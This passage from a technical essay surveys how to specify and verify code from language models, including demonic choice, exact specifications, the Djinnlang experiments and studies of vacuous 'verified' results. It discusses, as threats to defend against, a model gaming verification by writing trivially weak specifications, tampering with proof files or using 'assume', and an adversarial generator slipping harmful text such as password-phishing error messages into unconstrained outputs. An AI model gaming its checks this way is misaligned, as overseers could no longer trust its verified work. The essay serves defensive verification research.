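Dijkstra's wp corresponds to the strictest method, which follows one path. A program that is totally correct in his sense is also correct under the other three, but it can be correct under one of those without being totally correct in his sense.

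Systems built around code generators use all of these methods. One may run the first program the model returns, another may ask again after a crash, and a third may start ten candidates at once and take the first answer. Asking again lets a system tolerate crashes, and running candidates in parallel lets it tolerate endless loops. Neither helps with wrong answers, because the system stops as soon as it gets any answer. Harel briefly describes a more sophisticated method that tests each final state against the postcondition and backtracks if the test fails. Under this method, a program can count as correct even if some of its final states are incorrect. A system that generates code, checks its answer and tries again if the check fails is using a method of this kind.

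However, retrying makes proofs less modular. In one of Harel's examples, a program sets x to 1 or 2, and the next step continues if x is 1 and fails otherwise. With backtracking, the whole program always succeeds, because a run that fails with x = 2 goes back and sets x to 1. But the second step on its own fails when x is 2, which the first step allows, so a proof assembled from the two steps fails. Harel shows that Dijkstra's rule for running one program after another holds for the strictest method and fails for the other three. Anyone who relies on retries has to verify the retry loop and its contents together.

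*A Denotational Engineering of Programming Languages* (Blikle and Chrząstowski-Wachtel, 2019) uses a weaker definition, under which a program is totally correct if, from each permitted starting state, at least one run ends in the postcondition. A program that on [5, 3, 7] sometimes returns 7, sometimes returns 5 and sometimes loops forever is then totally correct. It is not partially correct, so total correctness no longer implies partial correctness. The implication still holds for deterministic programs, the only kind in Blikle's language, Lingua. But a checker that applies this definition to generated code with threads can accept a program that gives the right answer once in a million runs.

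### Refinement removes choices

A program refines another if it meets every specification that the other meets. What this requires of the outcomes depends on the correctness notion, as *The algebra of non-deterministic programs* works out:

S refines T for partial correctness if, for every σ, ⟦S⟧(σ) \ {⊥} ⊆ ⟦T⟧(σ) \ {⊥}. S refines T for total correctness if, for every σ with ⊥ ∉ ⟦T⟧(σ), ⟦S⟧(σ) ⊆ ⟦T⟧(σ).

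For partial correctness, S may have fewer final states than T but no new ones. For total correctness, the relation is called demonic refinement. Where T is certain to halt, S must also be certain to halt, with an outcome that T could have produced. Where T might loop, S may do anything.

Dijkstra's program for finding a position where a function is greatest may return position 1 or 2 when the values are 5, 7, 7. A program that always returns 1 for these values refines it for both partial and total correctness. An endless loop refines it for partial correctness only. Refinement can also hold for total correctness only. Suppose T loops on the empty list, and S returns 0 there and otherwise behaves like T. Then S refines T for total correctness, which requires nothing where T loops, but not for partial correctness, because 0 is a new outcome. S refines T in both senses exactly when, for every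 input, its outcomes are a subset of T's, counting looping (⊥) as an outcome.

We can treat a specification as a program that makes a demonic choice among all allowed outputs and may do anything outside the precondition. A candidate is totally correct exactly when it refines this program. This helps whoever writes the code that calls the candidate. Suppose the calling code prints the value at the returned position. If its author proves it correct for a demonic choice between positions 1 and 2, it stays correct with any accepted candidate. Testing it only with a program that returns 1 could leave an unnoticed dependence on that result.

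Replacing a component in this way depends on composing programs correctly. Demonic composition of S followed by T keeps a starting state only if T is sure to halt from every state S can reach from it. Refining either S or T then refines the whole program. With ordinary relational composition, which keeps a starting state if at least one path gets through, demonically refining a part may not refine the whole.

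### Choices without a bound

Consider a program that picks any natural number and counts down to zero:

```
x := ?;
while x > 0 do x := x − 1 od
```

Every run ends, because the loop makes as many passes as the number the first line picks. But no single limit on the number of passes covers all runs, because the first line can pick a number larger than any limit.

Apt (1984) proves in *Ten Years of Hoare's Logic* that if a program has a bounded number of options at each step and cannot run forever from a given state, then some number k limits the length of all its runs from that state. Without such a limit, the tree of runs would be infinite, and an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point must contain an infinite path. Ordinary guarded commands therefore cannot express `x := ?`, which sets x to an arbitrary natural number. A loop that starts x at 0 and adds 1 until a demonic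 choice stops it has the same final states, but it may also run forever, so only total correctness distinguishes it from `x := ?`.

The generator also has infinitely many programs to choose from. Even if every program a checker accepts halts on [5, 3, 7], there may be no step count within which they all finish, since a generator can always add a longer countdown. The specification therefore has to include a common time limit.

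Termination proofs need a stronger method when a loop contains unbounded choice. The usual method assigns a natural number to each state and shows that every pass lowers it. In Apt's example, the loop's first pass picks an arbitrary y and later passes count it down. No natural number works for the starting state, because the loop may make more passes than that number. Apt instead assigns it ω, the first infinite ordinal, which is larger than every natural number. The first pass lowers ω to the chosen y, and each later pass lowers the value further.

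The difficulty also affects the semantics, the mathematical account of what programs do. Körner, Bøving and Matheja (2026), in *Countable Nondeterminism in Weighted Programming with an Application to Mechanized Foundations*, restate a result by Apt and Plotkin: with choices among infinitely many numbers, any semantics that distinguishes halting from not halting is discontinuous. Continuity here means that for postconditions Q₀ ⊆ Q₁ ⊆ Q₂ and so on,

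> wp(S, Q₀ ∪ Q₁ ∪ …) = wp(S, Q₀) ∪ wp(S, Q₁) ∪ …

An example from Harel shows how this fails. Let S be `x := ?` and let Qₙ be "x is at most n". Together the Qₙ cover every natural number, so the left side contains every state. But no starting state guarantees x ≤ n for any n, so every set on the right is empty.

Continuity lets one work out a loop's weakest precondition in finite stages, by collecting the states from which the loop is sure to finish correctly within 0 passes, then 1, then 2, and so on. Without continuity, some terminating states appear in none of these stages. Apt's starting state, for example, enters only after all the finite stages, so the calculation has to continue into the infinite ordinals. Körner and colleagues add that soundness proofs for calculi of random programs typically rely on a theorem that requires continuity. Such a proof therefore does not automatically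 cover programs that can receive an arbitrary number from outside.

Random choice among infinitely many results doesn't cause this problem because, as Li and colleagues explain, the branches have to share a limited amount of probability. A program that flips a fair coin until it gets heads has no bound on its flips, but it finishes within n of them with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. If the coin flips are replaced by demonic choices, the program may never stop. Demonic branches have no probability to divide among them, so an unfinished run counts just as much after a million steps as after one.

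### Logics with both a demon and a coin

Generated code often runs in systems with both random and adversarial choices, such as a randomised algorithm that follows a model's suggestions. Zilberstein and colleagues designed Demonic Outcome Logic for such programs. In one case study, a program simulates a fair coin using a biased one while an adversary keeps changing the bias. They prove that the program terminates and that its two results are equally likely. In another, they prove that a randomised solver for logical formulas terminates even though an adversary controls some of its heuristics. A language model could supply those heuristics, and the termination proof would hold however poor they were.

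Li and colleagues cover a wider range of claims in Total Outcome Logic, including that a program always halts or that it sometimes does not. But for demonic choice, their rules for combining termination proofs require a bounded number of options. Körner and colleagues address the unbounded case. One of their example programs counts x down to 1 and then flips a fair coin. On one result the program finishes, and on the other a demon resets x to any natural number and the countdown starts again. The program halts with probability 1, because each countdown is finite and the coin eventually ends the program. The standard calculation of this probability takes ω² stages, an infinite sequence of infinite sequences. Körner and colleagues checked their main soundness results in the proof assistant Lean, which matters because plausible arguments about limits are often wrong in this area.

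### Restricting what the demon may choose

Many useful claims are false if the generator may write any code, but assuming it behaves well gives up the guarantee. A middle option is to fix a set of admissible code and assume the generator may choose any code in that set. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for models that analyse a fragment of a program without seeing the rest. A completion is any code that turns the fragment into a whole program, and a completion model is the set of completions treated as admissible. A claim that a bug can occur is correct if some admissible completion triggers it, and a claim that the code is safe is correct only if it holds for all of them.

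The main example is an AI-written bug report about cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to the report, a function might copy a string into a 40-byte buffer and overflow it. The function checks the string's stated length before copying, so whether the buffer can overflow depends on the missing code that supplies the string and its length. If that code follows the usual conventions, as the real cURL code does, the stated length is accurate and the report is wrong. If any code that compiles is allowed, the missing code could return an unterminated string of 40 characters and give its length as 20. The check would then pass and the buffer would overflow, so the report would be right.

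Liu and colleagues study bug reports for programs with missing code, and a generated component can be treated as that missing code. Shrinking the set of admissible components makes safety claims easier to prove and bug claims harder to establish, so someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the set. When the generator is untrusted, the reason for excluding a component also matters. Excluding components that return an inconsistent length is justified if a type checker rejects all of them, because the system then enforces the restriction. It is not justified merely because no sensible programmer would write such a component, since an adversarial generator would submit exactly that.

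### Using a model as an angel

Treating the generator's choice as angelic makes sense while people are still looking for a program. In *A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software* (Laurent and Platzer, 2025), a programmer writes a strategy, an ordinary program that leaves some choices for a language model to make at run time. The strategy defines a tree of possible answers, in which any answer that violates a stated condition is a failure. A separate policy determines how to search the tree and how much to spend on model calls.

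One of their strategies generates verified programs. It requests a candidate program, estimates how likely the candidate is to be correct, requests a proof that the candidate meets the specification, and checks that proof. The request for a candidate is itself a small strategy that writes unit tests first and returns only a program that passes them. The estimate is used only to decide where to search next, and a program reaches the end of the strategy only if its proof passes the check.

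If that check is sound, a hostile model can waste the budget or return nothing, but it cannot get a wrong program accepted. The programmer can also replace the policy or the model without weakening the guarantee.

### What a false assumption costs

Assuming a fixed distribution gives precise figures, but they can stop being valid without warning. If 3,000 independent samples from a model include no bad program, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand of its programs are bad. That figure no longer applies once the model changes. It was never valid if the generator was adversarial from the start, and the 3,000 good samples may have been part of the attack.

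If a search ends with a sound check, a mistaken angelic assumption wastes only time and computing. Without the check, the first bad program goes straight into use. In any system that tolerates rare errors, it is similarly risky to assume that the generator cannot see a random value or an input. In the example of the million lists, the failure rate rises from almost zero to 100% if that assumption is wrong.

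Restricting the demon to an admissible set of code leaves no protection against code outside that set. Wrongly assuming that choice is bounded does less harm. The program still halts, but any step limit derived from that assumption is wrong, which is serious if something else depends on a deadline.

The demonic assumption is the only one that doesn't reduce safety when it is false. If the generator is harmless, people have proved more than they needed to, and the checker may have rejected good programs whose proofs were too hard to find. These drawbacks may be too great for a throwaway script, but for code that an attacker would like to control, they are usually less serious than the consequences of another assumption being wrong.

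## Writing a specification that leaves no unwanted choice

Treating the generator as demonic protects people only from outputs that the specification forbids. If the specification allows several outputs for an input, the generator chooses one, and a sound checker accepts it.

Take the list [5, 3, 7] and limit outputs to the whole numbers from 0 to 9. The postcondition determines how much is left for the generator to decide:

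| Postcondition | Allowed answers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| r is at least 0 | 0 to 9 | 10 |
| No element exceeds r | 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
| r is in the list | 3, 5, 7 | 3 |
| r is in the list, and no element exceeds r | 7 | 1 |

The right answer, 7, satisfies all four postconditions, so someone who tries them out on a correct program will notice nothing wrong.

Counting the outputs a specification allows for only one input can also be misleading. The postcondition "r is in the list and is no smaller than the first and last elements" allows only 7 for [5, 3, 7], but it allows both 2 and 9 for [1, 9, 2].

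Models leave gaps like these when they write specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well models turn programming problems into Verus specifications, one model was supposed to require that paired numbers have no common factor above 1, but it required only that they not both be even, which allows the pair 3 and 6. For a problem that asked for the best rectangle, the same model wrote a specification that accepted any possible one. *The Specification Spectrum* includes a test for sorting programs that checks only whether the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes this test.

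### Unambiguity and existence

Two proof obligations close these gaps for every input at once. Let pre(x) mean that x satisfies the precondition, and q(x, o) that the specification allows output o for x. Unambiguity means that each permitted input has at most one allowed output:

> ∀x, o₁, o₂. pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

Existence means that it has at least one:

> ∀x. pre(x) ⇒ ∃o. q(x, o)

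Uniqueness and existence both have short proofs for the largest-element task. If o₁ and o₂ are both allowed, then o₂ is in the list and no element exceeds o₁, so o₂ ≤ o₁. Swapping the roles gives o₁ ≤ o₂, so they are equal. For existence, the only element of a one-element list is its largest, and the largest element of a longer list is the larger of its first element and the largest of the rest.

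A specification that meets both obligations is exact. All totally correct programs for it return the same output on every permitted input, and demonic and angelic choice of output are the same because only one output is allowed.

If existence fails for even one permitted input, no program can be totally correct. Dropping the precondition from the largest-element task has this effect, since no r is in the empty list. The contradictory specification "r is in the list, and r exceeds every element" fails existence for every input, because it requires r to exceed itself. It still satisfies unambiguity, because it never allows two outputs.

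If a specification is contradictory, a sound checker for total correctness rejects every program, so the harm is wasted effort. Under partial correctness, the checker can accept a program that loops forever. The worst case is a proof about other code that assumes the specification holds. If a proof assumes that some call returns a number greater than itself, any conclusion follows, including that the calling code is safe.

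A totally correct program proves that an allowed output exists for every permitted input, because it produces one. Trying to prove this beforehand is still useful, because people can discover a contradiction in the specification before a model searches for days for a program that cannot exist.

Compilers could check both conditions for simple formulas by 2010. *Software Synthesis Procedures*, by Kuncak, Mayer and colleagues, describes an extension to the programming language Scala that generates code from constraints. One example splits a number of seconds into hours, minutes and seconds, with minutes and seconds each from 0 to 60. The compiler warns that 0 seconds has two solutions, 0:0:0 and −1:59:60. Requiring minutes and seconds to be below 60 makes the solution unique. If the programmer also requires hours to be between 0 and 23, the compiler warns that 86,400 seconds, a full day, has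 no solution. The compiler can find these cases automatically because the constraints use only simple integer arithmetic, but for richer specifications somebody has to supply a proof.

Neither obligation refers to what the specification's author wanted. If the author wanted the largest element of a list, "r is in the list, and r exceeds no element" is exact but describes the smallest element instead. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a postcondition must accept every intended output and reject all others. Testing this requires examples of intended outputs, which the method alters slightly to see whether the postcondition still accepts them. For a list whose largest element is 7, changing the output to 8 would expose the postcondition "no element exceeds r" as too weak, because it accepts both. This search can find a second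 allowed output but cannot prove that none exists.

### Djinnlang

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, make both obligations a condition for compiling a program. Djinnlang is a language in which people write only constraints, and a language model writes all the executable code. The largest-element task is their opening example. With the list named a, it looks like this:

```
func largest(a: seq<int>) -> r: int
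requires |a| >= 1:
  r in a
  for x in a:
    x <= r
```

The last two lines never run, although they look like a loop. `for` means "for every", and each constraint in the body is a condition on r, so their order doesn't matter. The `=` sign means equality, not assignment. An `if` without an `else` doesn't constrain the output when the condition is false, which often makes the specification ambiguous.

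Compilation has four steps:

1. A conventional program called djinnc translates the constraints into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It writes one file that defines pre and q, and another that states the obligations and leaves gaps for the model to fill.
2. A coding agent fills the gaps. For each function, it must supply a terminating implementation and prove unambiguity, existence and the implementation's correctness. It must also prove any further postconditions on which callers rely, and show that the specification never applies another function outside that function's precondition.
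3. djinnc translates the constraints again, so the model gains nothing by tampering with the first file. It rejects the model's file if any obligation has changed or if the file contains a known way of skipping a proof, such as `assume`. Dafny then checks the proofs, with a limit of 120 seconds for each obligation.
4. If a check fails, the agent receives the error messages and tries again. Otherwise, Dafny compiles the implementation.

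Functions have to be exact, but Djinnlang also has relations, which may allow many outputs or none. Relations never run and are only used to write other specifications. Anyone who uses one in a function must remove the ambiguity there. For example, one relation links a list to all its rearrangements. A sorting function can require its output to be one of these and to be in ascending order, which leaves a single answer. The proof of unambiguity relies on ≤ being a total order on integers. The verifier flags the specification for any type where ≤ is not a total order.

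A specification can also use relations and functions in reverse. Henniger and colleagues define the conversion of text to a number by requiring that printing the number produces the original text. The constraint contains no method for reading digits, so the model has to find one.

Procedures are for side effects, such as printing. They were the hardest part to design, because constraints that all hold at once cannot specify the order of effects. So a programmer marks each effect with `do`, and djinnc turns the sequence into a step function that determines the next effect from the last completed one. The model implements the step function, which must be unambiguous like any other function. djinnc also generates a driver, which the model cannot edit, to carry out the steps.

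In Djinnlang, ordinary constraints in a procedure apply throughout its run. If a procedure sets x to "10", requires a to be the number that x represents, and then sets x to "hello", the verifier rejects it as contradictory unless the programmer limits the constraint to part of the run. A loop that performs effects needs a definite order, so it cannot iterate over an unordered set. Procedures must terminate unless the programmer marks them as meant to run forever. Djinnlang cannot yet express rules about a whole sequence of effects, such as "every opened file is eventually closed". It also doesn't support concurrency, and Henniger and colleagues regard combining concurrency with unambiguity as an open problem.

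### Results with two models

Henniger and colleagues gave three specifications to Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex. The first requires the lowest solution to a Sudoku in numerical order, or a correct report that there is none. The second requires compression in the LZ77 format with the fewest possible tokens, and the third requires an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models proved all 256 obligations without changing a specification.

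| | Sudoku | LZ77 | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 70 | 81 | 166 |
| Obligations | 61 | 63 | 132 |
| Claude: lines of code and proof, first version | 303 + 929 | 448 + 2,339 | 257 + 655 |
| GPT: lines of code and proof, first version | 76 + 348 | 72 + 206 | 187 + 395 |
| Claude: cost of first version | $51 | $236 | $73 |
| GPT: cost of first version | $4.31 | $8.87 | $3.02 |
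| Claude: run time after optimisation | 0.13 s | 0.63 s | 18.5 s |
| GPT: run time after optimisation | 47.8 s | 25.6 s | 189 s |

The run times are for a set of hard puzzles, 4 MB of text and a billion interpreter steps. Each model had one round of optimisation after its first verified version. Including that round, Claude took about 21 hours and cost $1,026 at list prices. GPT took 33 minutes and cost $47 by the reported total, although its itemised costs add up to about $40. The costs are not directly comparable because the two models' logs record different charges.

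Across eight workloads, GPT's optimised programs were about 9 to 370 times slower than Claude's. The first versions differed even more. GPT's Sudoku solver had not finished after 15 minutes on puzzles that Claude's solved in 0.65 seconds, and GPT's compressor crashed on every workload because it ran out of stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. Both GPT programs had passed verification, including a proof that they terminate, which evidently did not cover the machine's limited stack.

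The largest test was djinnc itself, which Henniger and colleagues wrote mostly in Djinnlang. Its specification has 4,088 lines and produces 2,106 obligations. GPT-6 Astra wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof to discharge them all, over several days and at an estimated cost of $1,950. To get started, the researchers had a model write a temporary translator in Python and checked its output by hand. The verified djinnc then produced the same obligations from its own specification and rechecked its own proof. The two translators therefore agree on one large input, but the comparison could miss an error they share.

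Four specifications are a small sample, and the researchers chose the three benchmark tasks partly because they suited elegant specifications. Models drafted those three specifications, and the researchers checked them carefully. Models also wrote 14 to 65 tests per task for the finished programs. The results are good evidence that current models can write the required proofs, but neither model was trying to cheat.

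Protection against a model that cheats depends on the trusted base, which includes Dafny and the tools beneath it, the drivers, the code that connects a program to the outside world, and djinnc's translation of constraints into Dafny. If that translation is wrong, the model may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. A model may also find neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the programmer then cannot tell whether the specification is contradictory, the proof is hard or the model is too weak. This did not happen with any of the four programs.

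### When a choice should stay open

Sometimes several answers are equally good, as in Dijkstra's program for finding a position where a function is greatest. For the list a = [7, 3, 7], counting from 0, positions 0 and 2 are both right. The natural specification, "i is a position in a, and no element exceeds a[i]", allows both, so it is ambiguous.

One remedy is a tie-break. If the specification also requires every element before position i to be smaller than a[i], only position 0 remains. A program that scans from left to right can meet this requirement with no extra work, but a parallel search can no longer return whichever 7 it finds first. *Compiling Hilbert's ε operator* (Leino, 2015) gives an example from Dafny with a larger slowdown. Picking any element of a set takes constant time, but picking the smallest takes time proportional to the square of the set's size. Much of that slowdown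 comes from Dafny's simple method of testing candidates one at a time, since a better program could find the smallest in a single pass. Some types also have no obvious notion of "smallest" to base a tie-break on.

Another option is to leave the specification as it is and let the generator choose. But Sestoft notes in *Programming language specification and implementation* that specifications have no standard way to mark whether the implementer makes such a choice once or the program makes it again on each run.

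Confusing the two can invalidate a proof. In one of Leino's examples, a function picks an arbitrary element from a set. The verifier concludes that picking from A ∪ B and from B ∪ A gives the same element, because the sets are equal. If the compiled function took the first element in memory, the two results could differ, and a verified program could reach a division by zero that the verifier had ruled out. Dafny therefore allows open choices in compiled statements but requires a unique result in compiled expressions, which must behave like mathematical functions.

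Callers may also come to depend on behavior that the specification doesn't promise. C++'s standard sort can put equal elements in any order, so if a program sorts the pairs (1, 1) and (1, 2) by their first numbers, either pair may come first. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes how such dependencies complicated a change of sorting algorithm. According to LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization*, a couple of thousand tests at Google depended on how sorting and selection algorithms ordered equal elements. LLVM added a debugging option to its version of the C++ library that shuffles the input before sorting, so that callers that depend on the order fail during testing. Shuffling exposes many of these callers, but an adversarial generator can write code that produces the unexpected order only on an input that no test covers.

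A proof can cover those inputs too. If a caller K uses position i in list x, it is indifferent to the choice when

> ∀x, i, j. pre(x) ∧ q(x, i) ∧ q(x, j) ⇒ K(x, i) = K(x, j)

If K returns the element at the chosen position, the proof is short. Neither a[i] nor a[j] exceeds the other, so they are equal, and K returns 7 for [7, 3, 7] either way. If K displays the position itself, the proof fails. Dafny's uniqueness rule requires K to give the same result for i and j, which Leino points out is weaker than requiring i = j. For the same reason, Djinnlang can let a relation be ambiguous as long as the function that uses it is exact.

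A tie-break is better when results leave the system, because nobody can prove anything about unknown callers. Proving indifference works well inside a program whose callers are all known, though each new caller needs its own proof. Leaving the choice to the generator makes sense only if people would accept the worst allowed answer on every input, and even then the choice could carry hidden information. Henniger and colleagues plan to relax unambiguity for details such as the wording of error messages. Even that is risky with an adversarial generator, because an error message could tell users to send their passwords to an attacker.

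An exact specification should not fix speed completely. Sestoft finds that a specification that includes the resources a computation uses may need extra nondeterminism to avoid ruling out reasonable implementations. An upper limit on time avoids this problem, because faster programs still satisfy it.

### Is an exact specification just a program?

Writing a specification that determines every output may amount to programming. Gabriella Gonzalez argues this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). Her example is Symphony, OpenAI's tool for managing coding agents. OpenAI invites people to generate the tool from a written specification, which contains database fields, formulas and pseudocode and is already a sixth as long as the accompanying implementation. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from the specification in Haskell, the result had several bugs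 and made no progress on a simple task. That failure is weak evidence against formal specifications, since Symphony's is mostly prose and nobody had to prove that the code met it. But her point about precision applies to formal specifications too.

Other evidence supports her. Sestoft shows that parts of a 1980 formal specification of the Ada programming language translate almost directly into F#, a modern functional language. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Djinnlang's figures are mixed. GPT's first LZ77 program has 72 lines of code and an 81-line specification, and djinnc's specification is nearly as long as its code. Specifications are shorter relative to the code when the program is optimised for speed. Claude's optimised interpreter has 1,440 lines of code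 and a 166-line specification.

Henniger and colleagues accept that an exact specification language is essentially a programming language, but argue that it is a better one. Specifications need less bookkeeping, and people can state the same fact in several ways and have the verifier check that the statements agree. Their specification for printing a number gives a formula for each digit and also requires each character to be between "0" and "9". Typing 100 instead of 10 in the formula leaves some numbers with no allowed output, so existence fails. Shifting an index by one leaves the first character unconstrained, so unambiguity fails. An ordinary program with either mistake might compile and run. While drafting djinnc's specification, the researchers found four mistakes because the model could not prove the resulting obligations.

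An older version of this dispute was about whether specifications should be executable. In *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, Fuchs (1992) argues that they should, because users can then try out the behaviour of future software and give feedback. He was answering Hayes and Jones, who had argued in 1989 that executability limits what a specification language can express and can lead to worse implementations. Djinnlang uses the kind of freedom Hayes and Jones wanted to keep when it defines reading a number as the reverse of printing it.

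Gonzalez is right that somebody has to decide every output, whatever the notation. But with an untrusted generator, the main reason to write a specification is to keep the generator from choosing outputs, rather than to save work. A trusted person could do this by writing a simple, slow program as the exact specification and requiring the generator to supply a fast program and a proof that the two always produce the same output. Repeating a requirement in several forms helps only when the forms conflict. If the author has misunderstood the task, every form may specify the same wrong output.

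## Checking that the specification matches the intent

A proof relates a program only to a specification, not to the user's informal intent, so it cannot reveal that the specification's author misunderstood the task. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean returning [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. Each reading can have an exact specification and a verified program, and neither proof shows which reading the user meant.

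Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe the problem with sets. Let U be the set of programs that the user would accept, and Sat(s) the set of programs that meet specification s. A checker can establish that a program is in Sat(s), but only the user knows what is in U. With an adversarial generator, the user is safe only if

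> Sat(s) ⊆ U

Councilman and colleagues expect the reverse, that Sat(s) contains all of U and more besides, because people leave details out of their requests.

Expert inspection of a specification helps, but experts miss errors. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a verified smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) was deployed with a flaw that allowed double spending. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had not caught this.

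A specification that doesn't match the intent is more likely to go unnoticed when the same model also writes the code. If the code and specification have different authors who misread the task in different ways, the proof will usually fail and somebody will investigate. But a single model can put the same mistake in both, and the proof then succeeds. Weak specifications are also easier to prove, so a model rewarded for passing verification has a reason to write them. In the extreme case, the postcondition is "true", which allows any result. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that a verifier accepts this postcondition.

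### Verified but Vacuous

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how little a verifier's acceptance can mean. They separate three questions about a generated program:

- Does the verifier accept it?
- Does its postcondition refer to a separate specification?
- Does that specification capture the requirement?

They check reference, which they call binding, with a quick test of the program's text. The test applies to systems that keep the specification and the implementation in separate Dafny files. A program passes if at least one of its postconditions names a predicate or function from the specification file.

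They tried this on a method that Yue Li, Georg Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues ran the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
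| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that passed the binding test | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. A likely reason is the example in the prompt, which shows a method with no postcondition and a list of expected results. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. It still proved other properties, such as termination, but not that the outputs were right. The evidence that most outputs were right comes from the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed, and not from the verification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single "verified" figure, not the method itself.

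The 1.9% figure needs more careful interpretation than the 94.7%. Binding is syntactic, and Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference does not prove a specification empty. For the largest-element task, a program that states both conditions in its own postcondition fails the test because it refers to nothing in the specification file. A program with the postcondition `IsLargest(a, r)` passes, even if the specification file defines `IsLargest` as always true.

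Vempaty and colleagues also evaluated their own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the binding test. Its agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, write the specification, the implementation and the proof. Among fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) failed hidden tests on a set of basic Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed them on LeetCode problems from VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust code. These failures could come from bad specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or errors in the tests, and the failure rates don't distinguish between these causes.

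Vempaty and colleagues also found that, of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed VeriContest's full set of checks, which also cover the precondition and postcondition. A correct program can therefore come with a specification that would do little to catch errors in another program. The exact rates may not carry over to other systems, since the team tested one model and evaluated its own system.

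### Running the postcondition on known outputs

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate a weak specification with the task of finding the largest element of a list. Their postcondition requires only that the result r be at least 0, so Dafny accepts a program that returns 0 for every list, including [5, 3, 7].

A specification is too weak if it allows a wrong output and too strong if it forbids a right one. Researchers often use "sound" and "complete" for specifications that avoid these faults, but they disagree about which term refers to which fault. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts right outputs, while Lee and Heo (2026), in *Expecto*, call it sound if it rejects wrong ones.

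A postcondition is a condition on an input and an output, so people can often test it on examples before any program exists. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the postcondition is "the result r is at least 0". This is too weak because it accepts 0 for [5, 3, 7], and too strong because it rejects the right answer, −2, for [−4, −2].

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) automates this test with Post2Exe, a tool that turns Verus postconditions into executable Rust programs. The correct outputs come from verified reference programs. To get wrong outputs, Xie and colleagues had a model write plausible but flawed versions of each program, used another tool to make small changes to the code, and altered some correct outputs directly. A typical problem has about 270 correct outputs and 2,600 wrong ones.

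Post2Exe could convert 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people reviewed the rest by hand. The tests exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak, which expert review during construction had missed. One was for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, where the answer is −1 and −1 if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or at least 0, so it accepted −9 and −8.

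Lahiri gives a similar example in Dafny. GPT-4 wrote a specification for listing the elements that two arrays share. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an empty result always satisfies it. Automated testing found the gap, and the corrected version requires an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both arrays. The corrected version still doesn't specify the order of the result, which trying to prove the specification unambiguous would reveal.

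*SpecRL* (2026) turns tests of this kind into a score, the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects, and uses it to train models to write specifications. The score depends heavily on which wrong outputs are chosen. For the input [5, 3, 7], the specification "r is at least 0" rejects −1 but accepts 0, 6 and 8, so it scores 25%. If all the wrong outputs were negative, it would score 100%. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that when a task has several right answers, altering one may produce another, and the test then penalises a specification for accepting it.

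### Changing the program or the specification

If a verified program already exists, people can test its specification by adding a bug and checking whether the program still verifies. Suppose a function should return the largest element of a list, the precondition limits the list to non-negative numbers, and the postcondition requires only that the result r is at least 0. A correct scanning loop verifies, but so does one with its comparison reversed, which returns the smallest element. The postcondition is therefore too weak. MutDafny makes such changes automatically. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) combines mechanical changes, such as swapping + and −, with subtler bugs that a model writes.

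An altered program may fail to verify for reasons unrelated to the postcondition. *Spec-Harness* examines specifications for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter. An exact postcondition scored 0.94 on a measure based on altered programs, and an inadequate specification scored 0.36. The postcondition "true" should have scored 0 but scored 0.09 because the verifier could not prove an unrelated range check in one altered program. The scores rank the specifications correctly but do not show what to repair.

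IronSpec, a tool by Goldweber and colleagues, instead strengthens the specification and checks whether the existing program and proof still pass. If they do, the original specification allows something that the program never does, and a person must decide whether that was intended. For example, if the proof of the scanning loop also establishes that r is in the list, it still passes when "r is in the list" replaces "r is at least 0". The original postcondition allows returning 0 for [5, 3, 7], which the stronger one rules out.

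With this and other checks, Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification errors across six real verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. But altering the specification finds nothing when the program and the specification share exactly the same mistake, which is to be expected when one model writes both. If the program returns the smallest element instead of the largest, and the specification requires exactly that, no stronger specification will pass.

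### Preconditions and expected consequences

If no input satisfies the precondition, every program is correct. The proof obligation that rules this out is

> ∃x. pre(x)

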